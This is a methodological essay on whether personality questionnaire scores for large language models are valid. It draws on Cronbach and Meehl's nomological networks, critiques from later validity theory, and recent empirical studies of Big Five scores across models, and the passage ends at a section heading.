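# Validating personality scores of language models: nomological networks, validity arguments and the causal account

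## What a personality score for a language model is, and what validity asks of it

Psychologists measure personality mostly by questionnaire. A person rates statements about themselves, a scoring key turns the ratings into numbers, and the psychologist reads the numbers as the person's levels of traits such as agreeableness. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many papers use the resulting scores to describe one model as agreeable or another as low in neuroticism. A trait score is a number that comes from answers to a questionnaire or task and that the researcher reads as the respondent's level of a trait. Whether that reading is justified is a question of validity, and psychologists have disagreed for most of a century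 about what validity is.

### From answers to a score

The usual questionnaires cover the Big Five, broad dimensions that summarise many of the differences in how people think, feel and behave: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. A common one is the BFI-2, which Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, developed from an older, shorter inventory. They call neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness". The BFI-2 has sixty items, twelve per trait. Each is a short phrase that completes "I am someone who...", and the respondent picks one of five answers, from "disagree strongly" (1) to "agree strongly" (5). Another inventory, the IPIP-NEO, has 300 items.

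Half the items on each BFI-2 scale are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement indicates a low level of the trait. This is to counter acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with items, and of others to disagree, regardless of content. Acquiescence is one form of response bias, a tendency to favor one option or one end of the response scale whatever the item says. If a scale has as many reverse-keyed as forward-keyed items, the effect of acquiescence on one half cancels its effect on the other.

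*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) uses two neuroticism items as an illustration, "I worry about things" (forward-keyed) and "I keep my cool" (reverse-keyed). On a five-point scale, the scorer subtracts the answer to the reverse-keyed item from 6, then averages the two values. Someone who answers 4 to the first and 2 to the second gets 4 and 6 − 2 = 4, which average to 4, a fairly neurotic score. Someone who answers 5 to both gets 5 and 1, which average to 3, and someone who answers 1 to both gets 1 and 5, which also average to 3.

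So a respondent that ignores the content lands exactly on the midpoint, and people's average scores are close to it. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that trait averages in one human reference sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that always repeats one option can look like a normal, balanced person. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested returned the same number for every item. Without the reverse-keyed item, the two content-blind respondents above would have scored 5 and 1 and looked like opposite personalities.

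### Putting the questionnaire to a model

A person can fill in a personality questionnaire with only the sheet and a pen, but a tester who gives it to a model first has to make several choices, any of which can change the score.

Studies differ in how much of the questionnaire is in the model's context when it answers. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the BFI-2 one item at a time. Each prompt contained a request to reply with a single letter, the inventory's own instruction, the item, five lettered options and the word "Answer:". The earlier items and the model's answers stayed in the context, much as a person can look back up the page. In their main analysis, Meyer and colleagues opened a fresh context for every item, so that no answer could depend on another. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, used a single message containing a description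 of a person, the scale labels and all the numbered items of an instrument.

It matters whether the items are asked in one conversation or each in a fresh context, because a model generates each answer from all the text that precedes it. In one conversation, an accident of wording could tip the first answer toward "agree", and the later answers could then fit with it. Fresh contexts remove this kind of consistency, which Lin (2027) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* is a property of the conversation and not evidence of a trait.

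The tester then has to turn the model's output into a score. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The tester can let it write freely and search the reply for an answer, or restrict the output to the permitted options. The tester can also compare the probabilities of the answer options directly and take the most likely one as the response, as Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) did in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. When the model does write, a setting called temperature controls how random its output is. At zero it always takes the most likely continuation, while at higher settings it samples, so the same question can get different answers. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked every item thirty times at a temperature of 1.0 and averaged the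 answers. For the seven models that expose their probabilities, these averages correlated at .999 with the averages implied by the probabilities, so the choice between sampling repeatedly and using the probabilities may be fairly harmless. Other choices are less harmless, such as Sühr and colleagues' decision to record a refusal to answer as "neutral", which is a reasonable convention but pulls the score toward the midpoint.

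### What is supposed to lie behind the answers

If a trait score is to be more than a summary of sixty ratings, something has to lie behind the ratings. Psychometricians, the specialists in psychological measurement, usually write the idea as an equation for the answer X to item i:

Xᵢ = aᵢ + λᵢξ + eᵢ

The latent variable ξ is an unobserved quantity in a statistical model that accounts for the pattern of observed answers. The constant aᵢ is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and eᵢ is whatever else affected that one answer. Respondents who differ on ξ differ on every item that depends on it, so the items correlate. But the equation doesn't specify what ξ is. The test is meant to measure a construct, which is a postulated attribute such as neuroticism. Fitting the equation recovers whatever makes the answers vary together, and on a badly keyed scale a habit of agreeing would have that effect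 just as neuroticism would.

The remaining term, λᵢ, is the factor loading, which is how much the answer changes when ξ changes by one unit. If both are standardized and only one latent variable affects the answer, the loading is the correlation between them, and its square is the share of the variation in answers that ξ explains. Sühr and colleagues examine the BFI-2 item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should load on open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people the loading was .60, so open-mindedness explains about 36% of the variation. In 100 runs of GPT-4 it was .25, or about 6%. The item was related almost as strongly to neuroticism (.24) and, negatively, to conscientiousness (−.21). They also dropped 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. This is one item and one model from 2023, so it is little evidence about models in general, but it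 shows that the same item, scored the same way, can carry a lot of information about ξ in one population and almost none in another.

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Lin lists three forms: similar scores on separate occasions (test–retest), similar scores from equivalent wordings (parallel forms), and agreement among the items of one scale (internal consistency). Researchers most often report the last, as Cronbach's α. For k items,

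α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the item variances, and α is zero. The more strongly the items correlate, the larger the variance of the total and the closer α comes to 1. α also rises with the number of items. By the equation for X, two standardised items that each load .60 on ξ correlate at .60 × .60 = .36, and twelve such items give an α of .87. Items that load only .25 correlate at about .06, but sixty of them still give an α of .80. Serapio-García and colleagues would class that as "good", although ξ explains only 6% of the variation in any single answer.

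### Why a reliable score need not be valid

Validity requires reliability. Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with everything else, and its correlation with an outcome cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. Lin gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of .40, whose highest observable correlation, even with a perfectly measured outcome, is about .63.

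A reliable score is not necessarily valid. Lin's example is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time, though you can learn almost nothing from it about how hot the water is. The same can happen with a questionnaire. If a crowd of respondents ignores content like the two described earlier, some always answering 5 and the others always 1, and the scale has only forward-keyed items, then the items agree perfectly and α is exactly 1, but the scale has not measured any trait. Meyer and colleagues found something close to this in real models, with α between .85 and .96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items and near or below zero on balanced ones.

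Balanced keying does not ensure that a model's description of itself matches how people see it, though. Contreras wrote new items about things that chatbots actually do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and keyed about half of them in reverse. The five resulting scales had α values of .93 or more. When 151 people rated samples of the same models' writing on the same five qualities, the average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was .09. Something systematic produced the models' answers, but on four of the five scales it had little to do with how the models came across to readers.

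### Who is the respondent?

Every statistic discussed so far (a loading, an α, a correlation with an outcome) describes variation across respondents. In a study of people, a respondent is clearly a person, but in a study of language models there are at least three candidates for what counts as a respondent, and researchers have used them all.

The respondent may be a trained model, as in the studies by Meyer and colleagues, with 56 models, and Contreras, with 25. A correlation then shows whether models that score higher on one measure also score higher on another. This design is the closest to an ordinary study of individual differences, but the samples are small by the standards of personality research and the models are not very independent. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed some 4,500 models, many of them descended from very few originals.

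The respondent may instead be a persona, a character that the prompt tells the model to adopt. Serapio-García and colleagues combined fifty short self-descriptions (one includes "I like to garden") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which makes 1,250 simulated respondents per model. A correlation across these respondents means that the descriptions and wordings that raise a single model's score on one test also raise its score on another. The correlation could be very strong even if the model had no characteristic level of the trait, just as a good actor could fill in two questionnaires consistently for each of fifty roles. Varying the prompts is sensible, since scores that don't vary can't be correlated. But Serapio-García and colleagues judged the variation not random enough for conventional factor analysis, the standard method for estimating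 loadings, and ran one only as an exploration.

The respondent may also be one sampled run, as in the 100 administrations to GPT-4. The model and the prompt stay the same, and runs differ only through random sampling. If the tester asks every item in a fresh context, the answers to different items are sampled independently, so the true correlation between any two items across runs is zero. Such correlations can arise only when earlier answers remain in the context and influence later ones. At temperature zero there is no variation to analyse. Lin warns against counting 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 participants, because doing so makes the results look far more precise than they are. Contreras, who also had repeated runs, weighted them so that each model counted once.

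These three kinds of correlation need not agree, even in sign. When papers disagree about whether model personality scores are valid, a useful first check is whether they studied the same population. Meyer et al. and Sühr et al. both regard the choice of unit as unsettled.

### What testers meant by validity before 1955

An early definition, which *Validity* (Bandalos, 2018) traces to 1939, held that a valid test measures "what it is supposed to measure". This is reasonable but hard to apply, because nobody could define most psychological attributes precisely enough to check whether a test measured them. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring had notoriously avoided this problem by defining intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. In practice, testers relied on two procedures.

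The dominant approach was to correlate the test with a criterion, some outcome or accepted measure that the tester cared about. J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. Testers spoke of predictive validity when the criterion came later, as college grades come after an admissions test, and of concurrent validity when they collected it at about the same time as the test scores. This approach works well when the tester cares only about the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) remark in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that an employer has no interest in whether an applicant can manipulate blocks, only in whether the block test predicts something useful.

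Validating a test against a criterion is a problem when the criterion is no better than the test. John Jenkins, who had helped the US Navy select combat pilots during the Second World War, warned that investigators tend to adopt criteria that are easy to count, which may capture only a minor part of the performance they care about. Cronbach and Meehl give an example in which someone proposes that counting the dots when copying a certain figure reveals "compulsive rigidity", and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is not obviously a better sample of rigidity than counting dots, so there is no good reason to call one the test and the other the standard. One could validate the psychiatrist's ratings against another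 criterion, but that criterion would then need validating too.

In the other procedure, content validity, the tester defines a universe of relevant tasks and samples from it systematically, without using outcomes. A test of single-digit addition is valid in this sense if its sums are a fair sample of single-digit sums. This suits school examinations, where a syllabus defines the universe. But no syllabus lists the acts that make up neuroticism, and two psychologists with different ideas of the trait would sample different acts.

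Traits had neither an agreed criterion nor an agreed universe of content, so Cronbach and Meehl proposed a new kind of validity for them. Language models have the same problem, but worse. For people, decades of research at least suggest which outcomes an agreeableness score should predict. For a chatbot, researchers would first have to decide which conversations count and who should judge them. In Contreras's study, the reliability of the human ratings was only .31 to .62, depending on the model. The content is just as hard to define. "I like to go to parties" is a fair sample of human sociability, but it is unclear what it samples in a system that has never been to one.

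There are four competing accounts of validity. Cronbach and Meehl hold that a test measures a construct when its scores behave as predicted by a network of laws about that construct. Samuel Messick treats validity as a single overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support an interpretation and use of scores, and he includes values and social consequences in that judgement. Michael Kane asks testers to state the chain of inferences from the answers to a conclusion or decision, then check whether each one holds. Denny Borsboom and his colleagues hold that a test is a valid measure of an attribute only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores.

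All four accounts were developed for human respondents, about whom psychologists already believed a good deal before they wrote any test items. There is no established theory of what a language model's answers to "I worry about things" express, if anything. Which of the four accounts fits such a respondent?

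## How a network of laws gives a construct its meaning

Cronbach and Meehl worked out their account while serving on an American Psychological Association committee that tried, from 1950 to 1954, to settle what a test developer should investigate before publishing a test. The committee's advice had to cover projective tests such as the Rorschach, in which people say what they see in inkblots and a clinician draws conclusions about their personality. Nobody could name a criterion against which to check many of those conclusions.

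Cronbach and Meehl treat the claim that someone has an attribute, such as anxiety, as a prediction that the person will, with some probability, act in a certain way in a certain situation. A tester can therefore support or undermine an interpretation of a score by checking its predictions, without observing the attribute itself.

### Test X and anxiety proneness

Their main example is an invented test X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, they need only report that correlation and describe the study. But if the tester claims that X measures anxiety proneness, someone can respond that it may instead measure academic aspiration, and that the students who care most about their studies sweat most at the bad news. If so, a threat to the students' finances should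 give a different result.

Cronbach and Meehl then add findings from more imaginary studies. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are, .55 with how much painful electric shocks impair their thinking, and .68 with the Taylor Anxiety scale, an existing questionnaire. Average scores are highest in patients with anxiety states, followed in order by patients with reactive depression, people without a diagnosis, and psychopathic personalities. X has almost no correlation with social class, vocational aim or values.

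The near-zero correlations are the strongest evidence against the aspiration reading, since ambitious students should want different careers from other students. The positive correlations don't support it either, because it is hard to see why ambition would make someone think worse under electric shock. The authors conclude that one can be fairly confident that X measures anxiety proneness, but only if the current theory of anxiety can accommodate all the positive correlations and doesn't predict any correlation where the studies found none. If that theory had predicted much more anxiety in poorer students, the near-zero correlation with social class would have counted against X. The same correlation can therefore count for or against a test, depending on the theory.

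### The six principles

Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. They set out six principles, which in paraphrase are:

1. To make clear what something is, scientifically, is to set out the laws in which it occurs.
2. The laws may relate observable things to each other, constructs to observable things, or constructs to other constructs. They may be statistical or deterministic.
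3. A construct is admissible only if it occurs in a network where at least some laws involve observable things, though a long derivation may separate the construct from them.
4. To learn more about a construct is to add laws to its network or make the existing ones more definite.
5. A new construct or law earns its place if it leads to further laws that observation confirms, or if it reduces the number of laws needed to predict the same observations. When observations don't fit the network, scientists have some freedom in choosing which part to change.
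6. Two very different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both of them to the same construct.

The example of test X includes two of the three kinds of law. The .60 correlation between sweating at the news of failure in psychology and sweating at the threat of failure in mathematics is a law between observables. The link between anxiety proneness and impaired thinking under shock is a law between a construct and an observable. The example lacks a law between constructs, but one could add that anxiety-prone people tend to have low self-esteem.

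On this view, anxiety is defined only by the laws it appears in. Similarly, a bishop in chess is defined by how it moves and captures, and examining the carved piece won't tell you anything more about what a bishop is. Anxiety proneness is whatever occupies a certain position among the laws about sweating, shocks, tenseness and so on.

The last principle would let a tester compare very different respondents. Physicists can't measure the temperature of the sun and of the gas in a room in the same way, but they call both "temperature" because their theory connects both procedures to a single quantity. Someone who calls both a person and a chatbot "agreeable", and means the same attribute, needs a theory that likewise connects both measurements to that attribute. Using the same sixty items for both is not enough, because under these principles the laws around a procedure determine what it measures.

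Cronbach and Meehl expected hard-headed colleagues to object that their approach would let testers defend any claim they liked. They answer that nobody can claim construct validation unless the network connects to observations and the steps of inference are explicit and public. They complain that many test developers had instead offered "a finespun network of rationalizations". They say a test manual should state which interpretation its author proposes, how well the author thinks the evidence supports it, and the evidence and reasoning behind it.

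Suppose that agreeable respondents endorse statements about cooperation, and that agreeable chatbots look for a compromise when a user disagrees with them. Then language models that score higher on the questionnaire should offer a compromise more often in a fixed set of scripted disputes. A sceptic can dispute any step in this chain of reasoning, and the final prediction can turn out false. If a paper only reports a high score and calls the model agreeable, a sceptic has nothing to check.

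### How much of the score is the construct?

A correct prediction shows at most that the construct has something to do with the scores. Cronbach and Meehl want the tester to also estimate what proportion of the variance in test scores is due to the construct. The tester usually can't compute this proportion directly, because no available measure corresponds closely enough to the construct, but can sometimes put bounds on it.

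Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a supposed test of creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation shows that the two tests share 16 per cent of their variance. At least 16 per cent of the reliable variance in the creativity test is therefore irrelevant to creativity, and at most 84 per cent can be relevant. Now suppose the test also correlates .60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that calls for an inventive solution. The puzzle is an imperfect but somewhat relevant measure of creativity, and it shares 36 per cent of its variance with the test. Creativity then accounts for between 36 and 84 per cent of the test's reliable variance.

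Further studies can narrow this wide interval. If the same test also correlated .50 with handwriting speed, and handwriting speed had nothing to do with creativity or arithmetic, another 25 per cent of the variance would be ruled out as creativity and the upper bound would fall to 59 per cent.

The two bounds are not equally secure. The lower one assumes that whatever the test shares with the puzzle is creativity. If persistence also helps people do well on both, some of the 36 per cent is persistence, so the authors call this bound tentative. The upper bound depends on how creativity is defined. Someone who thinks that creative people pick up more knowledge wouldn't accept that the overlap with arithmetic is irrelevant. So even this simple calculation requires some agreement about the network.

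Response habits can lower the upper bound too. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of interpreting data whose scores depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item. They also note that if scores change a lot when the tester says "make yourself look good to an employer" instead of "tell the truth", any one score can reflect a person's typical behaviour only to a limited extent. They warn against listing internal consistency under "validity" without further comment, because high correlations among items support an interpretation only if the theory of the trait predicts them. All of this applies to language models without much adjustment, and a tester can find that a model's scores change with the wording of the prompt without having a theory of what the model is.

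### When a prediction fails

According to Cronbach and Meehl, a prediction can fail because the test does not measure the construct, the network that produced the prediction is wrong, or the study tested the prediction poorly.

When a prediction fails because the study was flawed, the remedy is a better study. Deciding whether the test or the network is at fault is harder, because the prediction depended on both. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, some clinicians took certain Rorschach answers as signs of homosexuality, and the psychoanalytic theory of the day connected homosexuality with paranoia. If paranoid patients turn out not to give more of these answers, either the signs or the theory could be at fault. The result shows only that one can't rely on the link between the two. Where large and varied evidence already supports the theory, the tester should give up the interpretation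 of the test. Where the test has the stronger record, it is reasonable to revise the theory. They thought most cases in the psychology of 1955 lay between these extremes.

Anyone who revises the network must then collect fresh data. Suppose a researcher finds that anxious people don't sweat more under financial threat, and responds by splitting anxiety into a social type and an economic type. The researcher designed the split around these results, so the revised theory could hardly fail to fit them. New data can show whether the revised laws were merely tailored to the first sample, and the researcher should normally get those data before publishing the revised theory. A new way of scoring an old test needs the same check. Until then, practitioners should not base final decisions on the test. A test developer may privately blame the theory for the failed prediction, but this leads to delusion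 unless the developer goes on to do research with a better theory.

Contreras's result, a near-zero average correlation between models' self-descriptions and readers' impressions of them, has three possible explanations. The questionnaire may not have measured the qualities it was written for. It may have measured them, but the link between people's self-descriptions and others' impressions of them may not hold for chatbots. Or the readers' ratings, which were not very reliable, may have been a poor check on the questionnaire. No part of the network for models is yet well enough established to decide between these explanations.

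The demand for fresh data also takes some care to meet with language models. A tester can rerun a questionnaire in minutes, but the same models with the same prompts will mostly reproduce whatever peculiarities suggested the revision. Using different models or situations would be a fairer test.

### Pulling up by the bootstraps

This seems circular, because the tester needs a theory to check the test and measurements to check the theory. Cronbach and Meehl answer this objection with the history of the thermometer.

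People first noticed that some things feel hotter than others. A column of mercury is not an obvious index of hotness, but its expansion turned out to agree roughly with how hot things felt, and different observers agreed well on its readings. The readings also revealed regularities that touch could not. Samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rises almost linearly with the reading. Eventually the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of unobservable particles, also explained why mercury expands. By then touch, the original criterion, had become a minor and fallible source of evidence, and nobody would have rejected a thermometer because a room felt warmer than the reading.

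Intelligence testing developed in a partly similar way. Psychologists first took Binet's scale seriously because it agreed with schoolteachers' judgements, and would have dropped it otherwise. By 1955, if a child scored 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, a psychologist would look for what was distorting the teachers' judgement or holding back the child's work.

Measurement can start from something crude. Temperature measurement started from touch, and a questionnaire for language models could start from readers' impressions of chatbots. But people came to trust thermometers because the readings were regularly related to melting points and gas pressures, not because they agreed with touch. The questionnaire's scores would likewise need regular relations to other things, and these would have to be sharper than the impressions it started from.

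### What the account allows when theory is thin

The method would be useless for language models, and of little use for people, if it required a finished theory. Cronbach and Meehl make two concessions on this point that need a close reading, because a defender of model trait scores is likely to rely on them.

Cronbach and Meehl concede that a construct can be little more than an inductive summary. The researcher notices that certain observable things go together, names the cluster, and guesses that similar things will belong to it. In their example, a psychologist builds an intelligence test out of vocabulary, arithmetic, general information, finding similarities, reaction time and two tests of fine perception. Only the first four correlate with each other, so the psychologist drops the rest and redescribes intelligence as skill with words. This seems to work at first, because people with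 low scores also express themselves badly and misread complicated directions. But then a test that uses patterned blocks, with instructions given in mime, correlates strongly with the same cluster, which casts doubt on the verbal interpretation.

This example involves no unobservable entity. The psychologist didn't have to say what intelligence is made of or how it produces answers to make a claim that new evidence could weaken, because naming the cluster implied something about tests nobody had tried. A mere list of the tests that correlate isn't a construct, and results from new tests couldn't count against it.

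The other concession is that the network may be vague. One scale of the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, came from research on hospital patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Later studies found high scores in hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, nurses whose supervisors judged them unafraid of mental patients, and students who later dropped out of high school. It is hard to describe briefly a kind of behaviour that the hunters and the actors share, but the authors say that any clinician with even a superficial knowledge of the questionnaire would have guessed all of these results. The clinicians' rough idea of the trait was a sketch of a network, and it made correct predictions about very different groups. Such varied results are strong evidence for an interpretation, because a rival would have to predict all of them too.

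If the laws give a construct its meaning and psychologists know few of them, the meaning is vague. Cronbach and Meehl accept this even for anxiety. They say we won't know precisely what anxiety is until we know all the laws about it.

They also require that the people who use a construct accept substantially the same network, because public validation is impossible otherwise. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assaults on others and a colleague includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the colleague that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first psychologist that it doesn't. Agreeableness in a chatbot raises the same problem. One researcher may use the term for polite and cooperative wording, while another also includes giving way when the user insists on something false. A model that corrects its users courteously and never backs down would score high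 under the first definition and lower under the second, and no correlation can show which definition is right.

The account permits trait scores for language models. "Agreeable" could name a cluster of answers and behaviours, together with a prediction that certain untested behaviours belong to it. The model doesn't need to have feelings, or even anything much like a human trait. But the researcher has to specify the cluster before looking at the results, the cluster has to include behaviour outside the questionnaire, and other researchers have to mean roughly the same thing by the word.

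Without those conditions, construct validation becomes what methodologists call the "weak program". *Rethinking the Subjective Units of Distress Scale* (2025), an article about a clinical rating of distress, describes this as exploring correlations between a measure and other constructs with little regard for theory. Researchers can collect any number of such correlations and still not know what the test measures. Cronbach and Meehl require very little theory at the start, but it must make predictions that can fail.

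### Meaning without reference

In the best-known objection to the account, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The concept of validity* that validity theory concentrates on the meaning of terms when it should ask about their reference, that is, whether they apply to anything in the world. A network can give "intelligence" a meaning, but even in principle this does not show that the term refers to anything.

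Their objection is also practical, because a network's laws can fit more than one thing. Suppose a network contains just two laws, which say that intelligence goes with more general knowledge and with less criminal behaviour. If those laws alone fix its meaning, intelligence is whatever has these two relations. But years of schooling probably has them too, and so may parental income. Physics may have laws strict enough that only one quantity satisfies them all. Psychology doesn't, and the objectors doubt that its laws could single out more than a few psychological terms, if any.

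One reply is that more laws leave fewer candidates. For instance, a law about how intelligence changes later in life could exclude schooling, which ends earlier. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) blames the excess of candidates on the sparse networks that psychologists use in practice, and adds that researchers can enlarge these networks far more easily when the respondents are language models. This reply addresses the complaint about too many candidates but not the one about reference, since even a rich description can fail to fit anything.

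Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, and they had a theory about it and procedures meant to measure it. In *The end of construct validity*, Borsboom, Cramer, Kievit and colleagues (2009) argue that if validity reflects the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, then phlogiston measures were valid until chemists refuted the theory. They find this absurd, because phlogiston never existed and so nobody ever measured it.

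A defender of networks can say that the chemists had good reason to believe their measures were valid, but were mistaken. I think most people would naturally describe the case this way, and it fits Cronbach and Meehl's remark that a construct is at best adopted and never shown to be correct. But a defender who says this accepts the distinction the critics wanted, between having good evidence for validity and having validity. The network is then a way of finding out whether a test is valid, and something else has to make it valid.

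The critics' remaining objection is that correlations are not enough to show what an instrument measures. Height and weight correlate strongly, but bathroom scales don't measure height. The original account doesn't limit the evidence to correlations, however. It also recommends studying how people arrive at their answers, and it rates experiments that try to change the score above simply repeating the test. A few weeks of dieting, for example, would change the reading on the scales without changing a person's height. Still, the original account doesn't require that the attribute produce the scores, and for the critics this is all that validity means.

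### Laws, or the meanings of words?

In a newer objection, *Measuring the menu, not the food* (Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon, 2024) argues that many supposed laws between psychological constructs only reflect what the words mean. This objection applies directly to questionnaires, and even more to language models. In the paper's first example, a program that estimates similarity of meaning from text gives "it is raining" and "the lawn is wet" a similarity of .80, but "the sun is shining" and "the lawn is wet" only .44. These numbers come from text alone, yet they resemble the correlations one would expect from people's reports.

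Arnulf and colleagues then review research that applied the same method to a widely used leadership questionnaire. The program could predict roughly 80 to 90 per cent of the pattern in people's responses from the English wording of the items alone, although the respondents were Norwegians who had answered in Norwegian. Arnulf and colleagues conclude that the "nomological" network is often semantic. The answers correlate because the statements are related in meaning, and would do so whether or not the theory of leadership was true.

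This is a serious problem for a network made only of questionnaires, but much less so for test X, where the evidence included sweat and performance under electric shock. The meaning of "anxious" can't guarantee that people who score high on X will be the ones who sweat, even though anyone who knows the word might guess that anxious people do.

A language model has learned from text which statements tend to go together. If a far simpler program can recover most of a questionnaire's correlations from its wording, a chatbot could produce the expected correlations between two questionnaires without having either of the traits they measure. To tell whether it has those traits, we would need laws that connect its answers to something other than questionnaire answers.

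### More cited than carried out

Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues instead that the method is sound but that psychologists cite it without using it. They typically state that a measure "has construct validity", as if this were a yes-or-no matter, and often support the statement only with evidence of reliability. Few estimate how much of the variance is valid, which the 1955 paper called for. *Why Conventional Practices in Construct Validation Provide Limited Evidence of Construct Validity*, a recent preprint, likewise finds that some standard practices yield weak evidence and fall short of tests that could show the interpretation to be wrong.

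Schimmack reads a nomological network as what statisticians now call a structural equation model, a set of equations that link latent variables to measurements and to one another. He wants researchers to measure each construct by at least three independent methods, because with two there is no telling which one is responsible for a low correlation. With three, one can work out the share of each. If the construct is the only thing the measures have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, so for measure 1

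λ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

Schimmack reproduces data in which mothers, fathers and teachers rated how well a child listens. The correlations were .558 between mothers and fathers, .450 between mothers and teachers, and .436 between fathers and teachers. For mothers, the formula gives .558 × .450 / .436 = .58, so about 58 per cent of the variance in their ratings reflects what all three sets of ratings have in common. The figure is 54 per cent for fathers and 35 per cent for teachers. Parents see the child in the same home, which may inflate their figures. Schimmack reports that studies making such estimates typically find that 30 to 50 per cent of the variance in rating scales is valid.

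The same data show why we still need a theory to interpret a number of this kind. The adults also rated how organised the child was. Fathers' ratings of organisation correlated .437 with mothers' ratings of organisation and .432 with mothers' ratings of listening. In the full model, the latent variables for listening and organisation correlated .99. The three kinds of rater agreed about something, but their ratings could not show that it was listening in particular.

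Michael Kane doubts that such a programme is feasible in most areas of research, because the necessary theory is missing. Schimmack answers that this may be true of educational testing, but that psychologists do have causal theories of attitudes, personality traits and well-being, and that even rudimentary ones have been enough to estimate validity. Those theories are about people, however. A researcher could easily collect three kinds of measurement for a language model, for example its own answers, readers' ratings of its writing, and counts of what it does in scripted conversations. The formula would then give a percentage, but the researcher would still need some theory of language models to interpret it.

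## Do model scores relate to other measures and to behaviour as the trait predicts?

Nobody has worked out a full set of laws relating language models' traits to other measures and to behaviour, but several groups have tested individual links. Some researchers correlated scores from different questionnaires. Others compared questionnaire scores with people's impressions of a model, or with the choices it made in a task. The results depended heavily on the comparison and on whether the respondents were separate models or characters that one model played.

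### Agreement between questionnaires

Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models two Big Five inventories, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item BFI, and eleven questionnaires on related topics such as mood, aggression, values and creativity. Six of the models were base models, trained only to continue text. The other twelve were also instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further to do what a prompt asks.

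Each model answered as 1,250 simulated respondents. Each prompt told the model to respond "in a way that matches this description", gave a few sentences about a person, such as someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli, and then presented a single item. The researchers reused the same 1,250 combinations of description and wording for every questionnaire, so they could pair a respondent's score on one questionnaire with its score on another, as if one person had filled in both.

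Convergent evidence is a correlation between measures that should be related. The researchers correlated the two inventories' scores for each of the five traits, such as extraversion with extraversion, and averaged the correlations. Discriminant evidence is the absence of a correlation between measures that should not be related, such as extraversion on one inventory and agreeableness on the other. The researchers required the same-trait correlations to exceed the different-trait ones, ignoring signs, by at least .40 on average. The table gives the results for eight of the models. A number followed by B is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

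| Model | Training | Same-trait correlation | Lead over different-trait correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | base | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | tuned | .69 | .23 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | tuned | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | tuned | .90 | .51 |
| Llama 2 70B | base | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | tuned | .82 | .39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | tuned | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | tuned | .90 | .48 |

Scores on the two inventories were practically unrelated in all six base models. In the tuned models, same-trait correlations ranged from .28 to .90 and were generally higher in larger models than in smaller ones of the same family.

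The discriminant evidence is weaker. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for different traits correlated at .56 on average, .28 below its same-trait correlation of .84. In people, the Big Five correlate only weakly with one another. Only five of the 18 models reached the required difference of .40. So the two agreeableness scales may rank simulated respondents similarly while both partly reflect something broader than agreeableness, such as how admirable the described person seems.

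For criterion evidence, the researchers used the other eleven questionnaires. Agreeable people tend to be less aggressive, for example, and extraverted people report more positive moods. The larger tuned models mostly reproduced these patterns. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated .74 with valuing achievement and .73 with valuing conformity. But the model filled in all eleven questionnaires, so these correlations only add evidence that questionnaires agree with one another. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that using the same method for both measures could have produced the correlations.

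Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found a similar difference between base and tuned models. They gave the BFI and a questionnaire on self-regulation, the ability to control oneself and pursue goals, to six base models and their tuned versions. In the tuned models, self-regulation rose with conscientiousness and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism, as it does in people. In the base models, neuroticism had no reliable relation to self-regulation.

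The peer-reviewed version of the 18-model study, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, concludes that some models' scores are reliable and valid "under specific prompting configurations". This qualification matters because the prompts created the respondents.

### When the prompt supplies the trait

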